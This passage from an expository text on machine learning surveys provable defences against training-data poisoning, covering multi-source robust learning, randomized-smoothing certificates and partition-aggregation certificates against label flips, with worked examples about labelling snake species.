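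In the earlier example of five separate clusters of length measurements, one or two verified snakes show which cluster is real. A list doesn't help with ten unrelated species whose labels are evenly split. It has 1,024 entries, and the learner needs the same ten verified labels with or without it, one for each species.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, the learner is not told who supplied each example. *A Data Prism* (2017) studies a semi-verified problem in which the learner has this information. Many workers each answer a random selection from a set of n yes-or-no questions. Some share of the workers is reliable, meaning that each of their answers is wrong independently with a small probability. The others may answer however they like and may collude. The number of verified answers the learner needs depends on the share of reliable workers, the required confidence and the permitted share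 of wrong answers, but not on n.

As a simplified example, suppose 50 annotators each label the same 1,000 species. Ten are honest and always right. The other 40 form four teams, and each team agrees on a false set of labels that is wrong about half the species. The learner sees five sets of labels, only one of which is correct. A trusted label for a random species rules out any given false set with probability one half. After ten trusted labels, the chance that any false set remains is at most 4/1,024, or about 0.4 percent, so ten are almost always enough to identify the correct labels for all 1,000 species.

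But if one team lies about only a single rare species, its version will almost certainly pass the same ten checks. The guarantee allows a small share of wrong answers, so it gives little protection against an attack on one small group.

### Several sources, most of them honest

When most sources are honest, knowing who supplied which data can help identify the true labels, even without verified examples. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers a phone company that wants to learn which words people mean when they make a given typing error. Each user provides too little data to learn from alone, users differ somewhat, and a few may be trying to embarrass the company.

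Suppose each source provides a batch of B examples and a share η of the sources is dishonest. Since the batches are equally large, η is also the poisoned fraction of the data. The honest sources draw from distributions within a distance Δ of the true one. Qiao and Valiant prove that a learner can estimate the true distribution with an error on the order of

Δ + η/√B.

Their proof requires η to be below 1/900. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources.

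The √B comes from random variation among honest batches. For a species with mixed labels, the share of "venomous" labels in an honest batch typically lies within about 1/√B of the true share. The learner can detect a dishonest batch far outside that range, and one inside it can shift the average only slightly. With 100 labels per batch, the adversary's influence is about a tenth of what it would be if the learner could not tell which labels came from the same source.

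Qiao and Valiant's first algorithm estimates the probability of every possible subset of outcomes, so its running time is exponential in the number of outcomes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addresses the problem they left open of finding efficient algorithms.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extend the idea from estimating distributions to learning classifiers. They assume that every honest source draws from the same distribution and that fewer than half of the sources are corrupted. Their learner works as follows:

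1. For each pair of sources, it finds the classifier in the hypothesis class whose error rates on the two sources differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between them.
2. It trusts a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
3. It merges the data of the trusted sources and trains on them as usual.

Honest sources are close to one another, so they pass. A corrupted source can pass only by being close to at least one honest source, and then training on its data does little harm. The learner doesn't need to know η.

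With S sources, the excess error is on the order of

1/√((1 − η)SB) + η/√B,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest data, and the second is the price of the corruption. With 1,000 sources of 100 examples each and η = 10 percent, the terms are 0.3 and 1 percent (up to constants), while an honest source that learned from its own data alone would face 10 percent. So honest parties gain from pooling their data even though some of the others are malicious. If the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proof gives a fourth root of η in place of η, which Konstantinov and colleagues suspect is an artifact.

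A learner that merges the data without keeping track of where each example came from loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, on some distribution, its error exceeds η/(8(1 − η)) with probability above 5 percent, no matter how much data it has.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contributors are dishonest and send only mislabeled photographs of one venomous species, 10,000 in all. In the merged data, the false labels tie with the true ones if the species makes up 11 percent of the honest photographs. If the learner instead counts one vote per contributor, the true label wins even for a species that makes up 1 percent, because about 570 honest contributors have at least one photograph of it, against 100 dishonest ones. The adversary can outvote the honest contributors only on species that make up less than about 0.12 percent of the honest photographs.

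Adding contributors of the same kind doesn't protect those species, because the number of dishonest contributors grows in step with the number of honest ones who have seen the species. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, showing that the error stays above η/(8B) with noticeable probability, however many sources there are. The error can approach zero only if each source provides more examples.

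A developer who hires annotators has a simpler option, which is to assign the photographs at random. If 10 percent of the annotators are dishonest, they will label about 10 percent of the photographs of each species. For a species with 20 photographs, the probability that they label at least half is about 7 in a million. The problem is then close to malicious classification noise, where chance decides which labels the adversary may change. Random assignment doesn't restrict contributors who choose what to upload.

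### Certificates from random flips

A certificate requires no trusted labels, but it covers only whether flips could have changed a prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, gave what they describe as the first certificates of this kind for individual predictions under any data poisoning. In principle, their method has three steps:

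1. Flip each training label at random with a fixed probability q, train a classifier on the result, and record its answer for the test input.
2. Repeat this over all possible random flips. The final prediction is the most common answer, and p is how often it occurs.
3. Convert p into a number of flips that cannot change the most common answer.

Random flips blur the difference between two training sets that disagree on only a few labels, so the learner gives similar answers on both. The simplest version of the third step certifies r flips as long as

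r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.999, this gives 8 flips at q = 0.3 but only 1 at q = 0.1. More noise gives more flips for the same p, but it also lowers p, so the developer has to balance the two effects.

This formula can certify far fewer flips than the learner can withstand. For the species with 18 "venomous" labels and 2 "harmless" ones, if each training run uses a majority vote and q = 0.1, the noisy vote comes out "venomous" 99.99 percent of the time. The formula then certifies 2 flips, although 7 could not change the result. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a slower combinatorial calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same p. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) derives tight certificates for smoothing over labels from a more general theory, but its method has to estimate the vote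 by training an ensemble.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of classifiers by using least squares on fixed features. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A Chernoff bound then gives a guaranteed lower limit on p without sampling. The features must come from another data set or from the unlabeled inputs, because an adversary could influence features learned from the training labels.

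With a training set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an undefended network's answer on more than 99 percent of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels for each test image. With smoothing, 81.3 percent of test images had correct answers that were certified not to change under 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, half of the test images had correct answers certified against up to 175 flips.

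### Certificates from a vote over partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates with an ensemble of separately trained models. For label flipping, their method works like this:

1. Sort the training inputs without looking at the labels, and deal them out into separate partitions.
2. Learn features from all the inputs, again without labels.
3. Train one classifier per partition, using only the labels in it.
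4. Let the classifiers vote on each test input.

Each flip affects one partition and so changes at most one vote. If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up b, the number of flips that cannot change the winner is

⌊(a − b)/2⌋ if the winner also wins ties, and ⌊(a − b − 1)/2⌋ if the runner-up does.

The species with 18 labels against 2 fits this scheme if each photograph is its own partition and each classifier repeats the one label it was trained on. The vote is then 18 to 2. Levine and Feizi give ties to the label with the smaller number, which here is 0 for "harmless". The certificate therefore covers ⌊(18 − 2 − 1)/2⌋ = 7 flips, since an eighth would produce a tie and change the prediction to "harmless".

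With more partitions, the ensemble can certify more flips, but each classifier learns from fewer labels. On CIFAR-10 the trade was a good one:

| Partitions | Accuracy on clean data | Flips at which half the test images are still correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Much of this strength comes from assuming that the inputs are trustworthy. The best comparable figure on CIFAR-10 was 9 against an adversary who can insert or delete whole images. Wang and colleagues show that if their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, voting over partitions is optimal up to a constant factor when the base learner uses its data as well as possible.

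If 392 flips cannot change the ensemble's answer for an image, that answer does not rely on a small cluster of labels, since an adversary could reverse a majority vote in a cluster of 500 with 251 flips. But 392 is the median, so half of the test images lack such a certificate, and rare kinds of images may well be overrepresented among them.

### Looking inside the models

The partition certificate assumes that a single flip always changes a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates, for each partition, how many flips it would take to change that classifier's vote to each other label. It then finds the combination of vote changes that alters the ensemble's answer with the fewest total flips.

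For the first part, the paper uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a simpler kind of model, which compares the test input with every training input. Under strong enough regularization, a two-class network of this kind predicts the sign of

Σ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ),

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and Q measures the similarity of two inputs as the network sees them. This is a weighted majority vote, so the adversary's best attack is to flip the most influential labels first until the sign changes. Suppose 20 labels all say "venomous", and four of them have weight 4 while the rest have weight 1. The sum is 32. Flipping the four heavy labels brings it to zero, and a fifth flip reverses the answer, whereas an unweighted vote would take 11.

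With one such network trained on all of CIFAR-10, some test images were classified correctly and certified against up to 1,000 flips, or 2 percent of the training labels. The evaluation by Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500, the most that 1,000 partitions allow. In another test, an ensemble with 10 partitions certified a median of 219 flips, against 173 with 1,000 partitions. This drop suggests that splitting the data into many parts can lose robustness that the model already has, though these medians are not directly comparable with the 392 above because the base models differ. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for real networks they are approximations that improve as the layers get wider.

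*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends certificates against label flips to networks that classify nodes in a graph, such as papers in a citation network. It reports that the method scales to large graphs and covers an adversary who also changes the links.

### An unchanged answer and a true one

These certificates don't contradict the impossibility results, because a certified prediction can be false. Rosenfeld (2020) writes of such a prediction in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He considers this the right kind of guarantee for decisions about loans or parole, where the concern is that someone has tampered with the data to force an outcome.

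Even that guarantee depends on the adversary's budget, because the learner computes the certificate from labels that may already be poisoned. If the adversary flipped no more labels than the certificate covers, the clean data would have given the same answer. But suppose the adversary flips all 20 labels of a venomous species. The learner then receives 20 "harmless" labels and certifies its wrong answer against 10 flips, more than the 7 it certified for the right answer in the 18-to-2 group. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover the clean data, which differ from the poisoned data by 20 flips.

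Balcan and colleagues' reliable learners, discussed earlier, instead guarantee a correct answer, provided that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. For a learner that labels whole species, this means assuming that all the clean labels in a species agree. If the learner receives 18 "venomous" labels and 2 "harmless" ones, the adversary must have flipped either 2 labels or 18, so "venomous" is certain to be correct as long as the adversary could flip at most 17. The table compares the two guarantees for a species with 20 photographs, where ties go to "harmless".

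| Labels received (venomous, harmless) | Answer | Unchanged by up to | Correct if the clean labels agree and the adversary flipped at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 2 | Venomous | 7 flips | 17 labels |
| 14, 6 | Venomous | 3 flips | 13 labels |
| 10, 10 | Harmless | 0 flips | No guarantee |
| 0, 20 | Harmless | 10 flips | 19 labels |

The last column assumes that honest annotators agree. If they may disagree, then in the first row the learner can be sure only of the clean majority, and only if the adversary flipped at most 7 labels. This is the same guarantee that the certificate gives.

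A learner that knows the maximum number of labels the adversary can flip can also abstain when that many flips would leave either label possible. Suppose the maximum is 10 and a species has 20 photographs, all with the same clean label. The adversary can force the learner to abstain by flipping 10 labels to produce a tie, but it cannot make the learner give a wrong answer. For the snake app, answering "unknown species, keep away" is much better than wrongly answering "harmless".

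The learner may be unable to give answers for rare species. If the adversary may have flipped 1,000 of 100,000 labels, both answers are possible for a species with 1,000 photographs or fewer, so the learner has to abstain on it even if nobody has attacked. For species with up to 2,000 photographs, an attack can force it to abstain. A developer who wants answers for these species needs trusted labels, but the abstentions at least show which species need them.
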